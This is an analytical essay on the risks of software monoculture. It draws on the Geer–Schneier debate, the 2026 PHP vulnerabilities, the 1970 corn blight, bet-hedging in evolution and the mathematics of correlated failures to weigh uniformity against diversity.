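The threshold is a number of copies, so a program with only a tenth of a large market can still be well above it. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, objected in 2003 that any popular operating system attracts attackers. He pointed out that Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit share of the market, and he concluded that monoculture "has nothing to do with it". His example fits the formula and is consistent with the claim that more copies attract more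 attacks, though it does count against the 50% limit as a way to deter attackers. Gartenberg also noted that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from a leading security response center involved Linux or open-source products, but these counts don't show how many people exploited the flaws or what damage they did.

Evidence on the other side was also thin. Geer and Aucsmith debated the report in *Monoculture* (2003), where Geer wrote, without giving figures, that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop attracted nearly all attacks, whether counted by number or by type. If Windows ran on 95% of machines and suffered 95% of break-ins, its users would be no worse off than anyone else. A 95% share of attack types would be more serious, because each new exploit threatens every machine that has the flaw.

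Some attackers, such as spies and saboteurs, aren't after money. One target may be worth more to them than the exploit costs, so the attack is worthwhile even if the exploit works on no other target. Running different software elsewhere doesn't protect such a target, which needs the dedicated protection that Geer and colleagues recommended for unique systems.

### What diversity costs

Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. Companies standardize on one kind of computer and software because that makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Many also write their own applications, which they would have to rewrite for each additional system. He pointed out that an airline does not buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

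The costs are real, but the airline comparison leaves out the attacker. A design defect in an aircraft does not become more likely to cause a crash because other airlines have bought the same model, and shared repair can make a uniform fleet safer, as the A320 recall showed. With software, each buyer of the most popular program adds slightly to the reward for attacking it. A company with 1,000 machines that leaves a population of ten million lowers that reward by only 0.01%, yet it pays the full cost of moving. It also escapes exploits written for the popular program, which may be reason enough for some companies to move. But the company does not gain from the benefit to everyone else, so it can make Aucsmith's calculation correctly and still choose less diversity than would be best for all users together.

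Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had partly changed his mind by 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still considered uniformity dangerous but thought the original argument had treated computers as more alike than they are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. He wrote that the Storm worm affected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

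That is a success share s of roughly 0.1% to 1%, well below the 10% in the example. With c and g unchanged, the threshold rises from 100,000 copies to between one million and ten million. But a population of a billion is a hundred times larger than the higher figure. Even at 0.1%, the attacker would succeed on a million machines and take in $100 million. Differences between installations therefore protect most individual users of a very popular program but do not remove the reason to attack it. Storm is also an imperfect measure of how much machines differ, because it spread mainly through emails that tricked people into opening an attachment, and its low success share partly reflects how many people were not fooled.

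Schneier also thought the 2003 argument understated the cost of expertise. A company that ran half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would need more experts, though not twice as many, because some skills overlap. He considered one system locked down by experts far more secure than two systems run by people with less expertise. In the formula, good administration lowers s, and a company that spreads its administrators over two systems may raise s for both.

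### Any breach and total breach

Schneier argued that a mixed network is less secure than a uniform one, because an attacker can choose which of its components to attack. Whether he is right depends on how many components an attacker must compromise to cause serious harm.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaching any one version in a given period, and that breaches of different versions are independent. With k versions, the chance of breaching at least one is 1 − 0.99^k, and the chance of breaching all of them is 0.01^k.

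| Versions | At least one breached | All breached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 2.97% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If each version serves an equal share of the deployments, the average share breached is 1% in every row. With more versions, an attacker is more likely to breach at least one deployment but much less likely to breach all of them.

If a hospital group keeps the same patient records on all its systems, a breach of any one of them can leak the records. Running three versions of the software instead of one nearly triples that risk, so Schneier is right about this case. But three versions also cut the risk of a complete shutdown by a factor of 10,000, which matters more if the group's main concern is that some of its hospitals can keep admitting patients.

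The second case leaves a lot of room for worse administration. Suppose that splitting the staff's attention raises the chance of a breach from 1% to 10% for each of three versions. All three would still be breached together only once in a thousand periods, compared with once in a hundred for a single well-run version. But the chance of at least one breach would be 27%, which would be disastrous for the patient records.

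These figures are reliable only if the assumption of independence holds, and that assumption needs evidence even when different people wrote the versions. If an attacker who breaches one system can use it to enter the others, any breach can become a total one, and three versions are then worse than one by either measure. Geer and colleagues noted that machines without Microsoft software can suffer when Microsoft machines on the same network become infected. An organization that pays for several versions to keep some of its systems running therefore also has to isolate those systems from one another.

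### Varying the copies automatically

Much of the cost of diversity comes from designing and supporting several programs. Automatic diversity avoids most of that cost by making copies of one program differ in ways that users don't notice. In the most familiar method, memory layout randomization, the operating system places the program's parts at randomly chosen addresses each time the program starts. The program works as before, but an exploit that relies on knowing the address of particular code or data will usually fail. Other methods shuffle the order of the program's instructions or insert random gaps between its data.

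If the operating system chooses among 2^b equally likely positions, a fixed guess has a 1 in 2^b chance of being right, or 1 in 65,536 when b = 16. For an exploit that gets only one guess per copy, s then falls from 0.1 to about 0.0000015, and the attacker's threshold rises from 100,000 copies to about 6.6 billion. Randomizing positions also takes the developer less work than producing a second version of comparable quality.

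In practice the protection is often weaker. If a program restarts automatically after each wrong guess, an attacker may be able to keep trying, although tens of thousands of crashes should alert somebody. A second flaw that reveals the contents of memory can also reveal the layout, so the attacker no longer has to guess. And a wrong guess typically crashes the program. That is much better than letting an intruder take control of it, but an attacker who only wants to shut the service down can still use the flaw to crash every copy.

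Randomizing the memory layout also doesn't fix errors in the program's logic. A dosing program that mishandles 29 February will give the wrong dose wherever its code sits in memory. A login page that fails to check passwords will let an intruder into every copy.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), by the computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, argues that one well-managed program combined with automatic diversity is a sensible defense. The paper sorts attacks by what the attacker exploits. Configuration attacks exploit poor settings, such as an unchanged default password. Uniformity helps here because a few experts can work out good settings once and apply them everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the program, and automatic diversity can stop many of these. Trust attacks exploit a user or machine that the system has good reason to trust, as when an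 intruder logs in with a stolen password. Neither uniformity nor randomized layouts prevent these attacks.

This answers most of Aucsmith's complaint about cost, and it fits Schneier's preference for one well-guarded system. It does less to address the original concern of Geer and colleagues, because any error in the program's logic is still in every copy.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that, under the right conditions, let an outsider run code on a server. Both flaws were in parts of PHP that nearly every request to a website uses, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

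A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation has since called the delay a structural failure. PHP's popularity made the flaw more valuable to attackers and also slowed the repair, because a change to PHP has to work with everything people have built on it.

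On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began another audit as part of an OpenAI program. The program gives open-source projects access to AI security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and OpenAI and the security firm Wiz found more ways to exploit it over the next six weeks.

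If several defenders can find the same flaw within weeks, attackers may find it too. AI models also lower c, the cost of an exploit. If c fell from $1,000,000 to $50,000 in the earlier example, the threshold would fall from 100,000 copies to 5,000, and many programs once too obscure to attack would become worthwhile targets.

Repairing a flaw that attackers can exploit differs from repairing one that only causes accidental failures, because the patch shows attackers where to look. In an ordinary staged release, they could study the patch while most copies still lacked it. To prevent this, the PHP developers secretly gave their patches to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

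The secrecy broke down shortly before the planned release. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. The PHP Foundation accused the security firm Chainguard of shipping the fix early, which let attackers examine it before most users could install it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

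Attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked. An apparent first success came to light several days later, on decoy servers that researchers had set up to observe attackers, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026).

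In the formula, N was enormous but s was close to zero. According to Whittaker, the expected wave of break-ins did not come because the flaws were hard to exploit and the biggest hosts had already installed the patches. The defenders deserve credit only for the patching. The difficulty of the flaws was luck, as Whittaker says, and the next flaw in equally common software may be easier to exploit.

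A damaging campaign against unpatched Check Point security gateways began on 30 October. Jones (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*, describes a first wave against Israeli organizations, in which the attackers used software that destroys data, and a second wave from 2 November against organizations around the world. In some cases the attackers left political messages, so money was probably not their main aim. They also moved from the gateways to other servers, so a victim could lose data even if it ran quite different software behind its gateway.

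As late as 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security world had overreacted. The small number of confirmed break-ins doesn't settle the question, since the early patches and hasty shutdowns were meant to keep that number small. Some of the shutdowns may well have been unnecessary, because the flaws proved hard to exploit, but the people who ordered them could not have known that on 21 October.

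Many servers remain exposed. One analysis that Greig reports found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) with versions so old that they no longer receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. If so, patching only halves s and doubles the attacker's threshold, which is little protection for a program with millions of copies. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November the developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which their October fix had left partly open. Even owners who had updated promptly in October had to update again.

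## What crops and evolving populations show about uniformity

Security specialists borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one crop variety may cover millions of acres and a single disease can attack all of it. Agriculture has a longer record of such losses than computing, and researchers have tested crop diversity as a remedy across whole townships. Evolutionary biologists have calculated how much a type of organism loses when its members all do well or badly in the same years.

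### The corn blight of 1970

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. The mother plants must not pollinate themselves, so seed companies used to pay crews to pull off their pollen-bearing tassels by hand. From the early 1960s, many companies switched to the cheaper method of breeding mother plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a variant of the cell material outside the nucleus that leaves a plant without working pollen. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in the United States in 1970 carried this cytoplasm. Browning (1974) gives the total in *Diversity* as about 58 million acres, or more than a trillion plants.

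Those plants belonged to many different hybrids that shared this one trait. The gene that stopped the pollen also made the plants susceptible to a new race of an old and usually minor fungus, as the National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* explains. Nobody knew this when breeders adopted the trait. The hybrids were like separate versions of a program built around the same faulty component.

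Two plant scientists in Wisconsin had seen a similar weakness shortly before, with a different leaf blight. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), they planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that some had the Texas cytoplasm, and only the lines with that cytoplasm got the disease.

The new race of southern corn leaf blight damaged scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Between late February and June 1970 it spread through the southeastern states, and the wind then carried its spores into the Corn Belt. By late August it had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario.

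In July 1970 forecasters expected 83.1 bushels an acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, about 14% lower. Bauer gives the drop as 15%. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, also puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time, while *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives about 16%, or $8 billion in current terms. Bauer's figures include drought damage in some areas, so the fungus alone may have caused a somewhat smaller loss.

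Most of the crop survived, even though nearly nine plants in ten had the flaw, because the fungus needed warm, damp weather and the western Corn Belt was dry. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compared each county's 1970 yield with the yield expected from other years. Yields were far below expectation in the southeast but stable or higher in the north and west.

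A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 1972 that the country's major crops were genetically vulnerable. Duvick summarizes its findings in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*. Six inbred lines went into the hybrids on 71% of the land under hybrid corn, and six varieties covered 56% of the soybean land. The committee wanted farmers to grow more varieties, breeders to use more diverse parents, and the government to collect and store the old varieties that were disappearing.

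The plant pathologist Arnold Ullstrup wrote more bluntly that year that "never again should a major cultivated species be molded into such uniformity" (quoted in Truthdig's *The Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People*). *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful invention, rather than the breeders' blunder it is usually said to be. Bad luck explains why this particular trait turned out to be dangerous, but the companies chose to put it in almost the whole crop. A seed company that can't tell which of its traits has a hidden weakness has a reason to limit how much of the crop depends on any one of them.

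The Irish potato famine of the 1840s is the more famous example but a less clear one. A blight from abroad destroyed a crop that had little resistance to it, but about a million people died because the poor had almost nothing else to eat and the government's relief was inadequate. Potato crops also failed elsewhere in Europe in the same years, with far fewer deaths.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

The best-known test of diversity as a remedy, reported in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000), took place in Yunnan, China. The researchers worked with farmers and agricultural advisers to plant mixed varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept some single-variety plots for comparison. Rice blast, a fungal disease, was 94% less severe on susceptible varieties in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots, and those varieties yielded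 89% more.

According to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, farmers planted susceptible glutinous rice, which fetches a good price, among resistant hybrid rice, and the 89% gain was in the glutinous rice alone. If glutinous rice were a tenth of the harvest (an assumed share), the total harvest would rise by about 9%.

The trial covered 3,300 hectares in 1999, according to the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* (2007), and farmers were using the method on more than 200,000 by 2002. *Feet of clay* presents this growth as proof that the method works. The growth is good evidence, but some farmers may have adopted the method because advisers were promoting it.

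A mixture slows a disease because many spores land on plants they can't infect. Browning saw the same effect in Iowa in the 1950s, when susceptible oats had much less rust growing among resistant oats than growing alone. Iowa farmers later grew mixtures of oat lines with different resistance genes on more than half a million acres a year. But the protection depends on some of the plants being resistant, so two rice varieties that were both susceptible to blast would have gained little from being grown together.

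### Why long-run growth follows the geometric mean

A farmer who loses a crop can buy seed the next spring, but a wild plant has only the seed its own line has produced, so a bad year also reduces what can grow in every later year. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) gives a two-generation example. One individual has two offspring, who each have two, making four grandchildren. Another has three offspring, who each have one, making three grandchildren. Both lines average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one ends up larger.

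More generally, suppose a population multiplies by R₁ in the first year, R₂ in the second, and so on. After T years it has multiplied by

R₁ · R₂ · … · R_T.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many independent years, the average of log R approaches its expected value, so the typical growth factor per year is the geometric mean, exp(expected value of log R). With two equally likely kinds of year, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two growth factors.

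If good and bad years are equally likely, and a population triples in good years and stays the same in bad ones, its average yearly growth factor is 2 but the geometric mean is √3, or about 1.73. Over 20 years, the median outcome is ten good years and ten bad, which multiplies the population by 59,049. The expected size is 2²⁰ times the original, or more than a million times, because a few improbable runs of mostly good years pull up the average. A single year with a growth factor of zero wipes out the population, however large it has grown.

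Frank approximates the geometric mean as μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the ordinary average and σ² is the variance. Here that gives 2 − 1/4 = 1.75, close to the true value of 1.73.

### Variance that carriers share

The variance in that approximation belongs to the whole type, and it depends on whether the members have their good and bad luck together. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, separated these two things. Let σ² now be the variance in one individual's reproductive success, and let ρ be the correlation between two randomly chosen carriers of a genotype. The variance in the genotype's average success, R, is

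var(R) = ρσ².

This is the design effect in another notation, and 1/ρ is the effective number of independent carriers.

When average success is close to 1 and the two types are equally common, the first type has the long-run advantage if

μ₁ − ρ₁σ₁²/2 > μ₂ − ρ₂σ₂²/2.

Suppose the number of offspring has a variance of 0.1 for every carrier of either type. Type A averages 1.02 offspring, but its members all do well or badly together (ρ = 1). Type B averages 1.00, with ρ = 0.1. Type A scores 1.02 − 0.05 = 0.97 and type B scores 1.00 − 0.005 = 0.995, so B has the advantage even though its members do worse on average and face just as much individual risk. If both correlations were close to zero, the variance would hardly matter and A would have the advantage because of its higher average.

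Frank warns that the rule of maximizing the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps", because what counts in evolution is success relative to competitors. When a common type has a good year, its extra offspring compete mostly with one another. The full condition therefore multiplies each type's ρσ² by its share of the population, q:

μ₁ − q₁ρ₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂ρ₂σ₂².

On average, type A's share of the population grows when it is below about 27% and shrinks when it is above that. In a single large population, random swings eventually eliminate one of the types. If the types compete separately in many places whose good and bad years don't coincide, both persist, with A at about 27%. In this model, uniform behavior does a type little harm when it is rare but much more when it is common.

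### One genotype that hedges its bets

A genotype can lower ρ without any genetic variety, which biologists call bet-hedging. Some desert plants, for example, produce seeds that germinate in different years, so that a drought cannot kill them all.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates in a good year leaves four seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year leaves none. Seeds that stay dormant all survive. If a share g of the seeds germinates each year, the population multiplies by 4g + (1 − g) = 1 + 3g in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by

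(1 + 3g)(1 − g) = 1 + 2g − 3g².

Long-run growth is highest when g is one third. The population then doubles in a good year, shrinks to two thirds of its size in a bad one, and grows by about 15% a year in the long run.

If every seed germinated at once, the arithmetic mean would be higher, at 2 instead of 1.33, but the first bad year would wipe out the line. When only a third germinate, the correlation between two seeds' outcomes falls from 1 to about 0.29. The seeds all have the same genes and follow the same rule, but chance decides which ones wait.

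Copies of one program can also vary their behavior at random. Programs often wait a random time before retrying a failed connection, so that thousands of copies do not all return to a server at the same moment. In the running example, suppose the program can use either of two methods. Each has a 1% chance of failing everywhere in a given period, and they never fail in the same period. If all 1,000 copies use the first method, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 failures. If each copy picks a method at random, there is a 2% chance of about 500 failures. The expected number of failures is 10 either way, but the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.5, and about half the deployments keep working when a method fails.

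The copies must choose independently, because copies that start their random number generators from the same value will all make the same choice. Random choice also doesn't protect against a fault in code that both methods share. If one method is clearly better, using the other in half the deployments lowers average performance, just as dormant seeds miss the good years.

### Where the comparison fails

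Crop diseases differ from most software faults in that they evolve. A resistant variety "breaks down" when the pathogen produces a new race that can attack it, even though the plants haven't changed. Browning describes how this happened repeatedly with oats. A new family of varieties covered 98% of Iowa's oat land in the 1940s and then succumbed to Victoria blight. Farmers switched almost completely to another family within about a year, and new races of rust overcame that one too. Breeders then added another resistance gene, and another new race overcame it.

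Attackers adapt to software in much the same way, so the crop evidence bears most directly on security. An accidental fault, such as mishandling 29 February, does not get worse because more hospitals install the program. Most accidental faults also do not spread from copy to copy as the blight spread between plants, although the restarts in AT&T's network did spread between switches. When a fault does not spread, mixing versions limits the damage to the deployments that run the faulty version, but it does not protect those deployments as mixed planting protected the susceptible rice in Yunnan.

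Software can also often be repaired faster than a crop, because a farmer cannot make corn resistant once it is growing. Seed companies returned to removing tassels in 1971, but farmers still planted much susceptible seed that spring, especially in areas that had escaped the worst of the blight. According to Bauer, cool and dry weather did more than the extra resistant seed to keep the disease in check that year. By contrast, airlines corrected nearly all of the affected A320s within days of the recall.

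Crops are protected by the varieties breeders have in reserve as well as by variety in the field. Duvick found that in 1980 American breeders had 454 released corn hybrids and more than 7,600 candidates in advanced trials, and could turn to many of them if a new disease appeared. The software equivalent is an older or alternative version that still works and that the developer can install quickly. Keeping one ready costs less than running several versions all the time.

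Diversity does not protect a population whose members are all susceptible to the same thing. Brown's *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability* points out that the American chestnut was genetically varied, but a single fungus destroyed it as a major forest tree in about two decades. The wheat that rust destroyed on the Great Plains in 1916 and 1935 was also quite diverse. Only variety in resistance to the particular disease would have helped. Counting crop varieties can be misleading because many of them share ancestors, just as counting programs can be misleading if they share code.

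Nor does adding species necessarily make an ecosystem more stable. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied a mathematical model of S species that affect one another at random. Let C be the chance that one species affects another, and w the typical strength of the effect compared with each species' own tendency to return to its normal numbers. A large community is almost certain to be stable if

w√(SC) < 1,

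and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With C = 0.2 and w = 0.3, the limit is about 55 species. Real food webs are not random, and many are stable with more species than this. But May's result undermines the general claim that variety brings stability, and it puts the trouble in the interactions. Ten versions of a program that exchange data form 45 different pairs, any of which may turn out to be incompatible. Ten versions that never communicate do not have this problem.

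Uniform crops are often worth their risk. Average US corn yields rose by about 3% a year over the 50 years to 1980, according to Duvick, and the National Academies attribute about half of the gains in major crops to better varieties. Brown argues that uniformity need not make harvests less steady, because yields of the best genetically uniform hybrids varied no more from year to year and place to place than those of the best mixed ones. Uniform hybrids as a group did vary more. Duvick and Brown both worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred and had an interest in this conclusion, but the field data that Brown cites came from other researchers' experiments.

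These gains justify uniform hybrids better than they justify the Texas cytoplasm, which mainly saved labor in seed production. Companies stopped using the cytoplasm and kept the hybrids. The gains from hybrids could also outweigh an occasional disaster on the scale of 1970. A 15% loss once in 20 years averages 0.75% a year, so a uniform variety that yielded 1% more than a mixture would still produce more on average. Even if each loss carried over in full to all later harvests, as it does for a wild plant, the average loss would be only about 0.8% a year. A 90% loss once in 20 years would average 4.5% a year, but if it carried over it would reduce growth by about 11% a year.

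## Whether expected-value accounting leaves the shared risk out

The formula v − C/N, a copy's average value minus its share of the design cost, comes out the same whether a thousand copies fail one at a time or all together. That looks like a flaw in expected-value reasoning itself. In steps, the charge is:

1. The amortized account adds up the expected loss of each deployment.
2. Expected values add, whatever the correlation between deployments.
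3. The account therefore gives the same total for 1,000 copies of one program as for 1,000 independent programs.
4. Failures that happen together do more harm than the same failures spread out.
5. The account therefore omits a real cost of copying.

### A fixed price for every failure

Expected losses add, just as expected numbers of failures do. But what one deployment loses may depend on how many others fail with it. A hospital may lose an hour if its software fails alone, but a week if a thousand others are waiting for the same technicians. Copies and independent programs have the same expected total loss only if the loss from each failure doesn't depend on how many others happen at the same time, and the fourth step contradicts that condition. Anyone who thinks simultaneous failures are worse should therefore reject the third step. The argument works only against an account that assigns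 a fixed loss to every failure.

A developer can easily leave the shared risk out of an expected-value calculation. Suppose it tries the program in one hospital, records the loss from a failure there, multiplies that loss by p and subtracts the result from v. The loss was measured while everything else was working, so it excludes any extra harm from many copies failing at once.

Expected utility theory assigns a probability and a utility to each complete outcome, rather than a fixed loss to each failed deployment. "All 1,000 hospitals are down" is one of those outcomes. If the designer considers it far worse than a thousand separate breakdowns, its utility can reflect that, and a 1% chance of it then lowers the expected utility accordingly. The mistake is to assign a loss to each deployment separately and add up the losses.

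Russell and Subramanian corrected a similar mistake about scope. The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. If an agent does this for each decision separately, working out the best way to deliberate can take more effort than the decision justifies. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by judging whole programs instead of individual decisions. Their definition counts a shared failure only if the environment is the whole hospital network rather than a single hospital.

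In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes two ways to frame risky choices. A low-level agent, such as the owner of one self-driving car, faces a single risky situation. A high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, decides how thousands of cars will act and should consider the combined results. Assessing each deployment in isolation applies the owner's framing to a decision that only the designer makes.

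The third step also fails where a large population attracts attackers, because copying then raises even the expected number of failures.

### How the loss grows with the number of failures

Whether clustered failures are worse depends on how the total loss L(K) grows with the number of failures K. The loss is convex if each further failure adds at least as much as the one before. Jensen's inequality then gives

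expected value of L(K) ≥ L(expected value of K).

Because L is convex, it never drops below its tangent at the mean μ, so L(K) ≥ L(μ) + s(K − μ), where s is the slope of the tangent. K − μ averages zero, so the average of L(K) is at least L(μ).

If the loss is convex, the expected loss also has an upper limit. A convex curve that starts at L(0) = 0 stays on or below the straight line from there to L(N), so L(K) ≤ (K/N)·L(N). Taking expected values gives at most p·L(N), which is the expected loss of N copies that always fail together. No other failure pattern with the same average number of failures has a higher expected loss.

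Limited repair capacity produces a convex loss. Suppose technicians can repair 50 machines a day. The first machine in the queue waits 1/50 of a day, the second 2/50, and so on, so K machines wait K(K + 1)/100 days in total. Let each failure cost 1 unit, plus another unit for every day of waiting. The total is then very nearly

L(K) = K + 0.01K².

Ten simultaneous failures cause a loss of 11 units, and 1,000 cause a loss of 11,000. In the running example, 1,000 independent programs and the copies with r = 1 both average ten failures, but the expected loss is about 11.1 for the independent programs and 110 for the copies.

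The working paper *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* argues that when many of a firm's machines have the same vulnerability, an attack makes them fail together and repairs take longer, so the firm loses more on average. The paper contrasts this with insurance and investment, where diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged and appeals only to people who dislike risk. With software, even a firm that cares only about averages may want several versions. Firms that consider only the benefits of compatibility will standardize too much.

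A lack of substitutes has a similar effect. Suppose neighboring hospitals can take in the patients of up to 100 failed hospitals, with a loss of 1 unit per failure. Each further failure causes a loss of 20 units because the patients have nowhere to go. With independent programs, the spare places almost never run out, and the expected loss is 10 units. With copies, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together, causing a loss of 100 + 900 × 20 = 18,100 units, so the expected loss is 181 units.

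If each failure does the same harm no matter how many others occur, the total loss is linear in the number of failures, and an account that assigns each failure a fixed loss is complete. A faulty film-recommendation program may be an example, since one viewer's wasted evening is no worse because a million others had the same experience. In that case, expected loss gives no reason to pay for a second version.

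When a loss is concave, meaning that later failures add less to it than earlier ones, clustering failures lowers the expected loss. One example is a production line that stops if any of its 1,000 controllers fails, where each has a 1% chance of failing in a given period. The line would stop in more than 99.99% of periods if the controllers failed independently, but in only 1% if they were copies that all failed together. The expected number of failed controllers is ten in both cases, but failures after the first do no further harm.

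When a system collapses past a threshold, the harm is convex in the number of failures over one range and concave over another. Suppose a hospital network copes as long as fewer than 300 of its 1,000 hospitals are down, and collapses otherwise. With one version, the chance of collapse is 1%. With two or three independent versions in equal shares, the failure of any one causes collapse, so the chance rises to about 2% or 3%, as it did for a leak of patient records. With four versions of 250 hospitals each, at least two must fail together, so the chance falls to about 0.06%. A network that can run only two or three versions would therefore be less likely to collapse if it ran one.

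### When the number of losers is fixed

When the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, sharing a hiring algorithm may not change how many people end up without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the complaint that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person whom one employer rejects will be rejected everywhere. They reply that employers compete for the same people, so once the first employer has hired its favorite, the next takes the runner-up.

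In an example with three candidates, two firms hire one each, in turn. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate is left out in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and the candidate is left out in 12. The chance of being left out is one third in both cases.

A shared algorithm could still be worse if it excluded a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether it is more likely to do so than separate algorithms depends on how biased the available algorithms are assumed to be. If every algorithm ranks some group last, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still can, because a group may narrowly miss every job without coming last in any ranking.

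The philosopher Kathleen Creel objects to automatic résumé screening because it denies some applicants any human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a human reading is of little use to someone who does not get the job. But they accept that a shared ranking could exclude more people where nothing limits the number of prizes one person can win, as with film awards.

The reply is convincing where places are scarce and must be filled. Hedden and Raghavan extend it, as a first approximation, to loans, reasoning that lenders have a certain amount to lend. But a bank whose software wrongly rejects many good borrowers can invest the money elsewhere, so the number of loans may fall. The number of failures in hospital software isn't fixed either.

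Sharing an algorithm can nevertheless lower the average quality of hiring decisions. In one of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, 1,000 candidates each had a true value, which firms could estimate only with random error. Firms that made separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate, because the separate estimates contained more information. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but building it could mean repeating the work behind each one. In the simulations, the errors of separate firms are independent, which favors separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan think this independence is implausible, because people have common biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data.

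Firms may still choose the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an earlier model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which a public algorithm is slightly more accurate than each firm's private one. Each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, yet the two together would hire better people if both kept their own. They also cite a later result that the best arrangement is at most twice as good as the one that firms' own choices produce.

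### How many versions to buy

No such limit applies when repairs form a queue. Let C be the design cost of each version, p the chance that a version fails, and k the coefficient of K² in the loss. Suppose that D versions each serve an equal share of N deployments, that a failing version fails in all its deployments at once, and that versions fail independently (an assumption that experiments with separately written programs put to the test). If B versions fail, the number of failed deployments is K = BN/D. The variance of B is Dp(1 − p), so

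variance of K = N²p(1 − p)/D.

The expected value of K² is this variance plus the square of the mean, Np. Adding the design cost gives

total cost = CD + Np + k(Np)² + kN²p(1 − p)/D.

With N = 1,000, p = 0.01, k = 0.01 and C = 10, the total is 10D + 11 + 99/D. A fixed-price account leaves out the K² term and gives 10D + 10.

| Versions | Total cost at a fixed price per failure | Total cost with the K² term |
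|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 30 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 74 |
| 4 | 50 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 110 | 120.9 |

At a fixed price per failure, using one version is cheapest. Adding the K² term makes three versions cheapest, because the second saves 49.5 units of expected loss and the third saves 16.5, each for a design cost of 10, while a fourth would save only 8.25. With that term, ten versions cost slightly more in total than one.

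For the general answer, treat D as a continuous quantity and set the derivative of the total cost to zero:

C − kN²p(1 − p)/D² = 0, so D = N√(kp(1 − p)/C).

This gives 3.15 in the example, where all the costs are illustrative. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in the design cost reduces the best number of versions tenfold, which here means keeping a single version. Doubling the number of deployments doubles D if the number of technicians stays the same. At 10,000 deployments, the best number is about 31, and relying on one version would cost about 12 times as much.

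If the number of technicians grows in step with the number of deployments, k falls in proportion and D grows only with the square root of N. More technicians can also substitute for extra versions. With 500 repairs a day instead of 50, k would be 0.001 and one version would cost 30 in total, compared with 74 for three versions with the original staff. Hiring the extra technicians would be better if it cost less than 44 units per period.

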